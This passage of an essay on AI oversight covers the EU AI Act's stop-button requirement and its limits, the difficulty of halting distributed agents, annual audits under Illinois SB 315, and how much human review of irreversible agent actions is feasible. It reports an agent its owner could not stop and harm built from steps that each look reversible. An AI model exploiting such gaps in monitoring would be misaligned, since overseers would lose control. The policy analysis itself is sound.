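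These are good reasons to expect voluntary pauses to be rare and short, but they don't make unmonitored training safer. An incident also causes delays, and the company has less control over their timing. A common rule with outside verification would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, since rivals would have to stop under the same conditions.

### What the law expects of a human overseer

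Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This duty does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many agents will fall outside the duty even then. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent that helps train its developer's next model would not qualify just because a mistake could have serious consequences. The Act is also designed for systems that have clear boundaries when they go into use and fairly stable risks, but an agent can acquire new tools and start subagents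 during a task.

For systems that do fall under Article 14, a stop button is hard to provide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut down at a single point. Even a single agent can be difficult to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a safety director at Meta could not use her phone to stop her own agent. Someone also has to know that the system needs stopping, which for a large group of agents usually means relying on a monitor.

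According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. An auditor doesn't have to keep up with the agents, but monitoring systems change every few weeks and the audits happen only once a year.

A person can realistically approve a small number of important actions. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 300 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is irreversible, such as a payment or the deletion of a database. If ordinary software held each of those 300 irreversible actions until a person had reviewed it for five minutes, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, enough work for about three full-time people. The reviewers would have time to think about each action, and no monitor could let one through without them. They would still miss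 harm that an agent caused through a series of steps that each looked reversible.
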